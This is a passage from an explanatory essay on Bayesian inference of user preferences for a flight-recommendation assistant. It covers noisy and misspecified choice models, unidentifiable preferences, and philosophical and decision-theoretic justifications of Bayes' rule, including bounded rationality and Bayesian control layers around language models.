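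Qiu and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this test with simulated users who pick a flight other than their favourite with a fixed probability. Every assistant became less accurate as this probability rose. At probabilities between 10% and 60%, which Qiu and colleagues consider realistic, Gemma with Bayesian teaching was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant. They conclude that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic models, which are programs with explicit rules and probabilities.

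That conclusion is too broad, because the Bayesian Assistant that Gemma beat was built on the wrong assumption that users never make mistakes. Under its published likelihood, a single mistaken choice rules out the user's true reward function. The probability that the true function is still possible after five rounds is 0.9⁵ = 59% with 10% noise and 8% with 40% noise. Often no reward function fits all five choices, and the description of the program doesn't cover that case.

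A useful comparison is a program that allows for mistakes. If the noise level is ε, its likelihood should be 1 - ε for the best flight and ε/2 for each of the other two. With the correct prior and the most-likely-choice rule, this program would be at least as accurate on average as any assistant given the same choices, including Gemma. At 40% noise, each choice would triple the odds of a reward function that fits it against one that doesn't, rather than ruling out the second. At a noise level of two thirds, all three flights are equally likely to be chosen, so the choices give no information about the user's preferences.

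The test with people is harder to interpret because the Bayesian Assistant's uniform prior was also wrong for them. The lower accuracy could come from the prior, the likelihood or the list of reward functions.

Tsvilodub and colleagues repeated the flight task with some of the user's choices made at random. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy in the fifth round fell from 81.1% to 68.3% with one random choice and to 42.0% with three. Part of this loss is unavoidable. If three of the four choices before the fifth recommendation are random, only one reflects the user's preferences. Even an assistant that knew which one it was would have only as much evidence as after one ordinary round, when accuracy is 58%.

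They don't state which likelihood the program used for these users, so the experiment doesn't settle the question either. It does give some reason to doubt that Gemma handles noise well. The beliefs their probes decoded from Gemma were much too confident on the noisy dialogues. Their KL divergence from the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs rose from 0.25 without noise to 0.52 with one random choice and 0.58 with three. Raising the decoded probabilities to a power of about 0.2, which flattens them, brought the divergence below 0.1. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect the overconfidence comes from the probes, which they trained on dialogues without noise.

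Arcanjo and colleagues made the closest to a fair comparison. Using real people's survey choices, they compared a Bayesian program that has a softmax likelihood with a language model that received the same earlier choices in its prompt and predicted the next one directly. Across seven datasets, the language model was never significantly better than the program and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. This comparison differs from Gemma's test because the program started from a prior that a language model had supplied, and the competing language model had no Bayesian teaching. But it is evidence against the idea that explicit Bayesian updating fails with real people.

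### A preference that is not on the list

A likelihood that allows mistakes doesn't help with a user whose preferences are missing from the list. Suppose a traveller likes to leave around midday. The assistant shows departure times of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 for early to 1 for late, with everything else equal. It does this five times, and the traveller picks 0.5 each time. The assistant considers weights of -1, 0 and 1 on departure time, equally likely at first, with β = 5.

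| Hypothesis | Probability of picking 0.5 once | Five times | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers early flights (-1) | 0.178 | 0.00018 | 4.1% |
| Does not care (0) | 0.333 | 0.00412 | 95.4% |
| Prefers late flights (1) | 0.116 | 0.00002 | 0.5% |

The traveller has a strong and consistent preference, but the assistant is 95% sure there is none. After ten such choices it would be 99.8% sure.

In 1966, the statistician R. H. Berk worked out where the posterior ends up in such cases. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews this result and later extensions. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the user's real behaviour, as measured by KL divergence:

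$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{c} g(c)\log_2\frac{g(c)}{P(c\mid\theta,O)}$$

Here g(c) is the probability that the user actually picks option c, and when the option sets vary, the sum becomes an average over them. The midday traveller always picks 0.5, so the divergence is -log₂ of the probability that each hypothesis gives to that pick. It is 1.58 bits for not caring, 2.49 for preferring early flights and 3.11 for preferring late ones. Not caring is closer than preferring early flights by 0.91 bits, so each choice multiplies the odds of not caring over preferring early flights by about 1.9.

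The closest hypothesis depends on which flights the assistant shows. If the same traveller sees departure times of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and picks 0.5 five times, the assistant becomes 97% sure that the traveller prefers early flights. It would then recommend a flight at dawn over one at midday. With a correct model, the flights shown affect how fast the assistant learns but not what it eventually concludes.

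Jewson points out that this makes a bad likelihood more troublesome than a bad prior. The prior's influence shrinks as data comes in, but more data generally can't fix a wrong model. The width of the posterior is also unreliable when the model is wrong. An interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability need not contain the best-fitting value in 95% of repeated samples.

### Making the evidence count for less

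A common remedy for overconfidence is to raise the likelihood to a power w, called the *learning rate*:

$$P_w(\theta\mid c,O)\propto P(c\mid\theta,O)^{w}\,P(\theta)$$

With w = 0.5, two choices count as much as one normally would. After five choices, the assistant would be 78% sure that the midday traveller doesn't care about departure time, instead of 95%. This gives the designer more time to notice the problem, but the assistant is still moving toward the same wrong answer. The learning rate has no effect on the hard-choice likelihood, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power.

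In some problems, however, the learning rate makes a much larger difference. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) studied linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Their model assumed that the typical size of the random error was the same for every data point, but in their simulated data it varied. As they added data, the posterior moved towards models with more and more features instead of settling on a good simple one. The usual theorems about misspecified models don't apply to this case.

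Their remedy, SafeBayes, learns the value of w from the data. It tends to choose a small w when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. Grünwald and van Ommen call the results on their data "quite encouraging". Choices between flights differ from regression data, but they could plausibly have uneven errors too. For example, a traveller might compare expensive flights carefully and click on cheap ones without much thought. An assistant with a long list of possible features could then mistake the careless choices for evidence of complicated tastes.

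Five choices per user provide little data for choosing w, so a designer would have to estimate it from many users. According to Jewson, a single w also can't generally correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once. If the assistant is overconfident about departure time but not about price, lowering w slows learning about both.

### Flights the user never saw

Besides carelessness, a possible explanation for the click on flight C is that flight A was on the second page of results and the traveller never saw it. Four of the eight users would choose C if B were the only alternative: (-1, -1), (-1, 0), (-1, 1) and (0, 1). The correct hard-choice posterior therefore gives each of them probability 1/4. An assistant that assumes the traveller saw and rejected A is instead certain of (-1, -1).

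*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) analyses this kind of error. Its example is a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The assistant can even infer the opposite of what the user prefers. Suppose three flights take equally long, and a traveller who wants a low price picks the most expensive because the other two have sold out. If the assistant doesn't know that they had sold out, it infers that the traveller likes high prices.

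Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that watched a person demonstrate a route across a grid and inferred how much the person minded crossing lava. They tested several kinds of mismatch between the routes the person could choose from and the routes the robot assumed were available, and compared the robot's later behaviour with what it would have done had it known the person's actual options. In every category, the typical mismatch did not change the reward. But when the best route was unavailable to the person and each set contained routes the other lacked, the losses were sometimes ten times the worst loss in the related categories.

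They also proved that some mismatches cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and each set is equally likely to be the real one or the one the robot assumes, the expected loss is zero. This result doesn't apply to the peanuts, because noticing the cheaper pack would have changed the person's choice. An assistant that controls the screen can reduce the problem by recording which flights were visible, though the user may not have read them all.

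### Users who teach and users who change

A traveller who knows that the assistant is learning may choose flights to teach it. Someone who wants low prices and, to a lesser extent, short flights might take the cheapest flight, even though a slightly more expensive one suits them better, to make sure the assistant learns that price matters to them. Milli and Dragan's *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) calls such people pedagogic, and calls people literal if they just choose what they like best. An assistant can interpret choices as either literal or pedagogic.

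Milli and Dragan proved that it is safer for an assistant to interpret a user's choices literally than to treat them as lessons, as a pedagogic assistant does. They compared the reward that the user and assistant achieve together. With a literal user, a literal assistant does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because its assumption about the user is correct. A literal assistant also does at least as well with a pedagogic user as with a literal one, because the pedagogic user chooses whatever teaches that assistant best. So a literal assistant with a pedagogic user does at least as well as a pedagogic assistant with a literal user. The theorem assumes that pedagogic users teach optimally, which real people may not do.

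Preferences can also change. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether a traveller cares about price or time, and each choice the traveller makes favours one of these by 5 to 1. After ten choices that point to price, the traveller gets a job that pays for travel and starts choosing by time. The assistant needs ten of these new choices to get back to even odds. If it allows a 5% chance of a switch before every choice, two are enough to make time more probable than price. But if a traveller's preference never changes, the assistant can't be more than about 94% sure of it before seeing the next choice.

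A user may also have stable preferences but be learning which options satisfy them, like someone who discovers after a few trips that short layovers are stressful. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies this case. If the assistant assumes only that the user's choices get close to optimal on average over time, it generally can't recover the full set of preferences, because such a user may reveal nothing about how they rank the worse options. A softmax assumption allows guarantees, which depend on how often the user reaches each situation. But the assumption is unrealistic for a learner, because a softmax user must already know exactly how good every option is.

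### Preferences or mistakes?

Every remedy so far requires the assistant to assume something about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that the assistant can't learn both how people make mistakes and what they prefer from behaviour alone.

In the softmax formula, for example, only the product of β and the weights matters, so a (-1, 0) user with β = 5 has exactly the same choice probabilities as a (1, 0) user with β = -5. Both usually choose cheaper flights, but the first user wants low prices and the second wants high ones, so they need opposite recommendations. The assistant can't tell them apart from their choices, whatever flights it offers. If the designer treats positive and negative values of β as equally likely, the average weights stay at zero no matter how many choices the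 assistant observes, and the posterior-mean rule can't recommend anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the argument for any kind of behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, the process that turns rewards into actions. The same behaviour fits a perfectly rational planner paired with a reward for doing exactly what the person does, a planner that always chooses the worst action paired with the opposite reward, and a planner that ignores rewards.

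Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. The three explanations above are hardly more complicated than a description of the behaviour itself. A true account of what someone wants and how they go wrong contains more information, so it is probably more complicated. They conclude that an assistant needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that it can't learn these from observation.

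One reply is that the necessary assumptions can be very weak. Requiring β to be positive, so that people tend to choose what they like, rules out the contrary traveller. But it doesn't resolve subtler cases, such as whether someone who always pays for refundable tickets and never cancels values the reassurance or overestimates the chance of cancelling. The assistant should keep recommending refundable tickets if they value the reassurance, but perhaps not if they overestimate the chance.

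The assistant could also ask the user. This adds useful evidence, but the assistant still has to assume how the answers relate to the user's preferences. In Qiu and colleagues' test with people, ratings and choices disagreed 40% of the time, and the data don't show which was mistaken.

A designer could also study mistakes where the preferences are known. In their flight game, for example, Lin and colleagues assigned the player's reward function, so they could see when the player departed from it. Applying those error patterns to other users assumes that people make the same mistakes with their own preferences as with assigned ones. The assumption is reasonable, but behaviour alone can't confirm it.

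### Remedies and their costs

An assistant can *learn how reliable the user is* by treating each combination of weights and β as a separate hypothesis, with β restricted to positive values. In the example of the careless click, suppose β is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 20. After both choices, the assistant gives β = 1 a probability of 77%, because a reliable user would be unlikely to make both. It gives the user's true weights a probability of 23%, compared with 44% when β was fixed at 5. The assistant learns less about the weights because it must also learn β from the same two choices.

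Learning β can also make a preference missing from the model look like carelessness. For any positive β, a traveller with a weight of -1, 0 or 1 on departure time would choose 0.5 from departure times of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 no more than 34% of the time. The midday traveller chooses 0.5 every time, so the assistant's best fit treats this consistent person as someone who chooses almost at random.

A *fixed error rate* is simpler and prevents any single click from ruling out a hypothesis. With a rate of 10%, one choice can change the odds between two hypotheses by at most a factor of 18. But the assistant also learns less from each choice a careful user makes. When a traveller who wants cheap, short flights picks C from the first set, the assistant is only 72% sure of that preference instead of certain.

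An explicit "none of these" hypothesis addresses missing preferences more directly, but it needs a likelihood too. Giving all three flights equal probability is useless for the midday traveller, because a user who doesn't care about departure time would choose in the same way. A better version assumes that the user has some fixed tendency to pick the earliest, middle or latest flight, and treats all such tendencies as equally likely at first. It gives five middle picks in a row a probability of 1/21, compared with 1/243 if the user doesn't care. If this hypothesis starts at 5%, it reaches 64% after the five choices.

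The assistant then has good reason to think its list is incomplete, but it still doesn't know what the traveller wants. It can ask, or the designer can add the missing preference if someone thinks of it. For example, a hypothesis that midday is best, with the reward falling by the distance from 0.5, would reach a probability of 60% after the same five choices, even with a prior of 1%.

A *predictive check* compares the user's choices with what the model predicts. The designer must choose in advance what to compare, such as how often the user picks the middle departure time. A low probability alone doesn't show that the model is wrong, because any particular sequence of five picks has a probability of 1/243 for a user with no preference among three departure times. Checking more patterns also raises the chance of a false alarm, which reaches 64% with 20 independent checks that each have a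 5% false-alarm rate.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) use a more general check in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They measure how far a set of judgements is from the best-fitting single utility function. Under such a function, someone who would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another should also be willing to pay $20 to exchange the second for the first. They applied the check to language models' estimates of people's preferences and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. An assistant that uses such estimates as evidence may therefore have a misspecified model even if the user is perfectly consistent.

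A similar check for flights would count how many of a user's choices the assistant has to discard before some reward function fits the rest. The count is one for the traveller who clicked on C by accident, but it would also be one if flight A had been hidden, so the check can't identify the cause. With only five rounds, it also can't reliably distinguish an occasional slip from a lasting mismatch, so designers will learn more by pooling results from many users.

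The assistant also needs a plan for when a check fails. Freedman and colleagues suggest falling back on a safe default when a person does something that is impossible under the model. A flight assistant, for example, could show all the options without a recommendation. The default does little harm if it is rare. But if real travellers contradict the model as often as Qiu and colleagues' participants contradicted their own ratings, an assistant with the hard-choice likelihood could use the default for a large share of its users.

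## What kind of standard the Bayesian ideal is

An assistant can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still misjudge what a real traveller wants, so using the rule as a standard needs some justification. Philosophers and statisticians have defended it by appealing to bets, average losses and the accuracy of beliefs. Their arguments concern how an assistant's probabilities should fit together, but don't determine which prior or likelihood it should use.

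### Bets that lose whatever happens

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used betting to argue that a person's probabilities should obey the ordinary laws of probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, someone gives both a claim and its negation a probability of 0.51. By those probabilities, 51 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. Together the two tickets cost $1.02 and pay exactly $1, so anyone who buys both is certain to lose 2 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. De Finetti called probabilities *coherent* if nobody can construct a Dutch book against them, which requires them to obey the laws of probability.

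That argument covers beliefs at a single moment. The philosopher David Lewis devised a version for updating, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose the traveller in the small example is about to choose from A (0.1, 0.9), B (0.9, 0.2) and C (0.4, 0.4), and the assistant assumes that users always take the best flight. Three of the eight users would pick A, and two of those three want a low price. After seeing A, the assistant should therefore give "wants a low price" a probability of 2/3. Suppose it plans to be cautious and go only to 1/2. Before the choice, a bookmaker sells it three bets at prices that are fair by its current probabilities:

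| Payout | Condition | Price |
|---|---|---|
| $48 | The traveller picks A and wants a low price | $12 |
| $32 | The traveller picks B or C | $20 |
| $8 | The traveller picks A | $3 |

The assistant pays $35. If the traveller picks B or C, the assistant gets back $32. If the traveller picks A, the assistant gets $8 and sells the $48 bet back to the bookmaker for $24, which is a fair price now that the assistant's probability is 1/2. The total is again $32, so the assistant loses $3 either way.

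An assistant could refuse to bet, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* treats the loss as a sign that the assistant's valuations conflict, rather than as a real danger. It also reports Bas van Fraassen's objection that the bookmaker has to know the faulty plan in advance, so the argument counts only against adopting such a plan, not against changing one's mind without ever having had a plan. Gallow goes further and argues that betting arguments about updating are invalid.

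Van Fraassen's objection matters less for an ordinary program, because its code fixes the plan. But a language model that samples its answers might, after seeing A, give a probability of 1/2 half the time and 5/6 the other half. As long as its possible beliefs average out to the correct posterior, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit against it.

There is also nothing wrong with 1/2 itself. Bayes' rule gives exactly 1/2 if the assistant thinks users pick one of the two worse flights 40% of the time, or if it thinks users never make mistakes but initially considers the (0, 1) user twice as probable as each of the others. The bets only show that the assistant can't combine the original prior and likelihood with a plan to move to 1/2.

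### The smallest average loss

Another defence of Bayes' rule starts from the recommendations an assistant makes. Let L(θ, a(D)) be the loss when a user with reward function θ makes the choices D and the assistant then recommends a(D). The average loss under the prior is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_D P(D\mid\theta)\,L(\theta,a(D))=\sum_D\Big[\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(D\mid\theta)\,L(\theta,a(D))\Big]$$

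The right-hand side groups the same losses by the choices the assistant sees. The assistant can minimise the total by minimising each bracket separately. Each bracket weights a user's loss by prior times likelihood, which is the posterior before rescaling. So the policy with the smallest average loss is to update by Bayes' rule and then minimise the expected loss.

This proof assumes a prior. The statistician Abraham Wald instead compared policies case by case, which here means user by user. One policy *dominates* another if its average loss is no larger for any user and smaller for at least one. A policy that nothing dominates is *admissible*. As Duanmu and Roy explain in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), the two approaches nearly coincide when there are finitely many possible users and all losses are finite. Every admissible policy then minimises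 the average loss across users under some prior, and every policy that minimises it under a prior giving each user a nonzero probability is admissible.

The case of two possible users shows why every admissible policy is optimal under some prior. Each policy is a point on a graph, with its average loss for one user on the horizontal axis and for the other on the vertical axis. An assistant can also choose between policies at random, which fills in the straight line between any two points, so the set of available points is convex. An admissible policy lies on the lower left edge of this set, where a straight line can touch the set without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the relative probabilities of the two users in the prior. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) sketches the argument for more general cases and credits the result to Wald's 1947 work.

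The test rules out very few recommendations. After the traveller picks A, the users (-1, 0), (-1, 1) and (0, 1) are still possible. If the next flights are (0.2, 0.3), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1), all three users prefer the longest flight to the most expensive one, so recommending the most expensive flight is a mistake under any prior. But the price-only user likes the cheapest flight best and the other two users like the longest best, so dominance doesn't determine which of those two flights to recommend.

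An assistant that ignores the user and always recommends the cheapest flight is admissible, barring ties for cheapest, because no other policy does as well for a traveller who cares only about price. It is the Bayesian policy for a prior that puts all its probability on that traveller, so an assistant can meet Wald's criterion of admissibility without learning anything about the user.

When the weights are continuous, some admissible policies don't minimise the average loss under any ordinary prior. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) shows that an admissible policy is still Bayesian for a prior that gives every possible user some probability, if those probabilities can be infinitely small. The flight task doesn't need this extension because it has only 624 users.

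### The most accurate beliefs

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, set decisions aside and ask which way of updating should lead to the most accurate beliefs. One measure of inaccuracy is a penalty of (1 - p)² for giving probability p to a true claim and p² for giving it to a false one. If the assistant sees the traveller pick A and assumes that users never make mistakes, the expected penalty for its belief about low prices is 0.222 at a probability of 2/3, 0.25 at 1/2 and 0.333 at certainty. Bayes' rule gives 2/3, the probability with the lowest expected penalty.

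A measure of accuracy is *strictly proper* if any set of probabilities has a better expected score than every alternative when the expectation is calculated with that set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* states that if the measure is strictly proper, and the evidence will show which one of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true, then the plans with the highest expected accuracy are exactly those that follow Bayes' rule. A user's choice among three flights meets the condition on evidence, but a conversation fits it less easily because the designer can't list in advance everything a user might reveal.

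The expected penalties are calculated from the assistant's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If users actually make mistakes 40% of the time, the cautious assistant, with a belief of 1/2, has an expected penalty of 0.25 and does better than one with a belief of 2/3, whose expected penalty is 0.278.

Not everyone accepts that a rational agent must maximise expected value. The Encyclopedia describes work by Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow, who replaced this requirement with a rule that takes risk into account and arrived at a different way of updating. Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew gave a proof that doesn't rely on the requirement but makes somewhat stronger assumptions about the measure of accuracy. They showed that anyone who plans to violate Bayes' rule could have had another prior and plan that together are more accurate whatever happens. This still doesn't identify a correct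 prior, because many combinations of prior and plan have no such alternative.

### Coherent, optimal on average, or good for this traveller

These arguments most directly support the claim that Bayesian updating is *coherent*, meaning that the assistant's beliefs before and after a choice are consistent with each other. Anyone can check this from the assistant's probabilities without knowing anything about travellers.

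The claim that the assistant is *optimal on average* is much stronger. It requires users to occur as often as the prior implies and to choose as the likelihood describes. The flight task meets these two conditions, apart from the complications with ties, because Qiu and colleagues generated the users themselves. With real participants the conditions failed, and language models trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant were more accurate than the assistant itself. Even with the correct posterior, an assistant also has to use a recommendation rule that suits the score.

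An assistant can be optimal on average and still not be good for a particular user. If the traveller who picked A cares only about price, the Bayesian Assistant recommends the flight at (0.6, 0.8), which has a reward of -0.6 for this traveller, while the one at (0.2, 0.3) has a reward of -0.2. The recommendation was the best on average for travellers with that history, but this traveller would have been better off with an assistant that always picks the cheapest flight.

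The flight task also counts a recommendation as correct when it matches the flight the user would choose. A real traveller may keep booking 6 am departures to save money and regret it every time. An assistant could predict those bookings perfectly and still give bad advice. To judge the advice, a designer would need evidence about how the trips went as well as which flights the traveller chose.

### The dispute over ideal models of the mind

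Psychologists have long argued about what a match with an ideal model explains. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished the problem a mind or machine solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that runs it. A program that lists all 624 users and one that draws samples from the posterior can solve the same problem with different procedures. John Anderson built on this distinction in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) with a method he called rational analysis. The researcher specifies a person's goals and environment, assumes as little as possible about the mind's limits, and derives the best behaviour. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

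Tenenbaum, who has built Bayesian models of this kind for 25 years, reports in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) that they now give quantitative predictions in virtually every area of thinking that behavioural scientists have studied. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that researchers using such models ignored evidence about mental processes and rarely measured the environments they assumed. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis added that researchers could adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities until a model fitted almost any result, and that simpler non-Bayesian models usually predicted behaviour just as well.

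Such adjustments are easy to make in the small example. Suppose a person sees the traveller pick A and estimates a 1/2 chance that the traveller wants a low price. The Bayesian answer was 2/3, but a researcher can explain the difference by saying that the person expects users to make mistakes 40% of the time, or thinks the (0, 1) user is especially common. Either explanation could be true, but if the researcher picks one only after hearing the answer, the fit is no evidence that the person used Bayes' rule.

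*The Imaginary Fundamentalists* (Nick Chater and colleagues, 2011) replied to Jones and Love that hardly any Bayesian researchers held the extreme position they attacked, and that many did study mental processes. *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* (Thomas Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) replied to Bowers and Davis that they had misunderstood how researchers use these models and hadn't compared the Bayesian approach with specific alternatives. These replies defend the research programme, but if researchers chose a model's assumptions to fit the data, the model still needs to be tested on new data.

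The objection about adjustable assumptions has little force against the main comparison in the flight task, because Qiu and colleagues fixed the prior and likelihood before seeing the scores. The objection does apply when someone explains a language model's mistakes by saying that it reasons correctly from an unusual prior. Wald showed that any admissible policy fits some prior, so this explanation needs a separate measurement of the prior, such as the one Qiu and colleagues attempted with Gemma.

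The other objections still apply when the experimenter fixes the assumptions. Two systems can make the same recommendations by different procedures, so researchers also probe and edit models' internal activations. The experimenter's environment may also be nothing like the one in which people or language models learned their habits.

### When computation is limited

The Bayesian ideal ignores the cost of thinking. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), which asks for the best program that a given machine can run:

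$$\ell^{*}=\arg\max_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(\ell,M,E)$$

Here M is the machine, 𝓛_M is the set of programs it can run, E is the environment and V is how well the program performs there. If the machine is too slow to find the ideal action in time, the best program will choose a different action. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied a similar standard to people in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They look for the mental strategy that best balances the quality of decisions against the time and effort they take.

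Suppose the traveller has picked A and the assistant has to recommend one of the flights at (0.2, 0.3), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1). With the exact posterior, it recommends the longest, is right 67% of the time and gets an expected reward of 0.133. A quicker assistant draws one user at random from the posterior and recommends that user's favourite. It is right 56% of the time and gets an expected reward of 0.111. If the inconvenience of waiting for the exact calculation outweighs the 0.022 gain in expected reward, the quick guess is better overall, even though it ignores most of what the assistant could know.

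This affects how to judge reasoning models that spend thousands of tokens checking a posterior they have already found. They match the exact answer, but an assistant that stopped earlier might serve users better. However, limited computation does little to excuse errors in the flight task, where an exact update takes very little work. The bounded standard can also make many mistakes look like efficient shortcuts if researchers choose how heavily to penalise computation, and which strategies are available, after seeing the behaviour. Both therefore need to be measured independently.

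### Which part of the system should be Bayesian

If a program can do the calculation with little compute, the language model may not need to do it. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), argue for this division of labour in systems that combine language models with other tools. One layer of such a system decides which tool to call, when to ask a person and when to stop, and they want that layer to be consistent with Bayesian reasoning. They would let the language models work in any way that makes them useful.

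One reason is the amount of computation required. A fully Bayesian language model would have to keep a probability distribution over its billions of parameters, which Papamarkou and colleagues consider out of reach in realistic systems. Another is that a model's next-word probabilities don't measure the right uncertainty. They can be spread across several phrasings of the same answer, or be high for a fluent sentence even when the right decision is unclear.

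In one of their examples, a controller has to judge whether a piece of code will pass its tests. It treats each message z from a language model or tool as evidence about the outcome y and updates its belief r:

$$r_t(y)\propto r_{t-1}(y)\,p(z_t\mid y)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α plays the same role as the learning rate in the previous section, but each source has its own α. Suppose the controller starts at 50%, and two reviews each favour "passes" by 4 to 1. If the reviews are independent, the probability rises to 94%. If both come from the same model, they probably miss the same things. Setting α to 0.5 for each makes them count as one review together, and the probability rises to 80%. The controller requests another review only if its value of information exceeds its cost.

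A travel assistant could divide the work the same way. Tenenbaum describes a related approach in which a language model translates sentences into a probabilistic program, which then does the inference.

*Position* presents its examples as starting points and doesn't test them in experiments, so the evidence has to come from other studies. In Gan and colleagues' simulation, a small statistical program picked apps much more accurately than a language model that had the program's probabilities in its prompt. But the reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested guessed animals at least as well with a prompt as with a separate program. Papamarkou and colleagues themselves accept that prompting works well for short or low-stakes tasks and that little evidence shows it needs an explicit Bayesian layer. They expect such a layer to matter more as tasks get longer and mistakes more serious.

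The general arguments for Bayes' rule don't settle whether a system should store probabilities either. Wald's result concerns what a system does, and a system can behave like a Bayesian one without storing any. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can produce good decisions without an explicit belief. They favor storing one for practical reasons. The system can then weigh the benefits of asking another question against the drawbacks, and developers can inspect the belief behind a decision.

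The likelihood is a more serious difficulty, because the controller needs to know how probable a given message would be under each hypothesis, and messages in ordinary language vary endlessly. Papamarkou and colleagues propose to learn these probabilities from past cases with known outcomes and to reduce α when the evidence is doubtful. That is feasible for code, because running the tests shows whether the prediction was right. There is no such test for a user's preferences, because a booking is evidence about them only under some assumption about how people choose.
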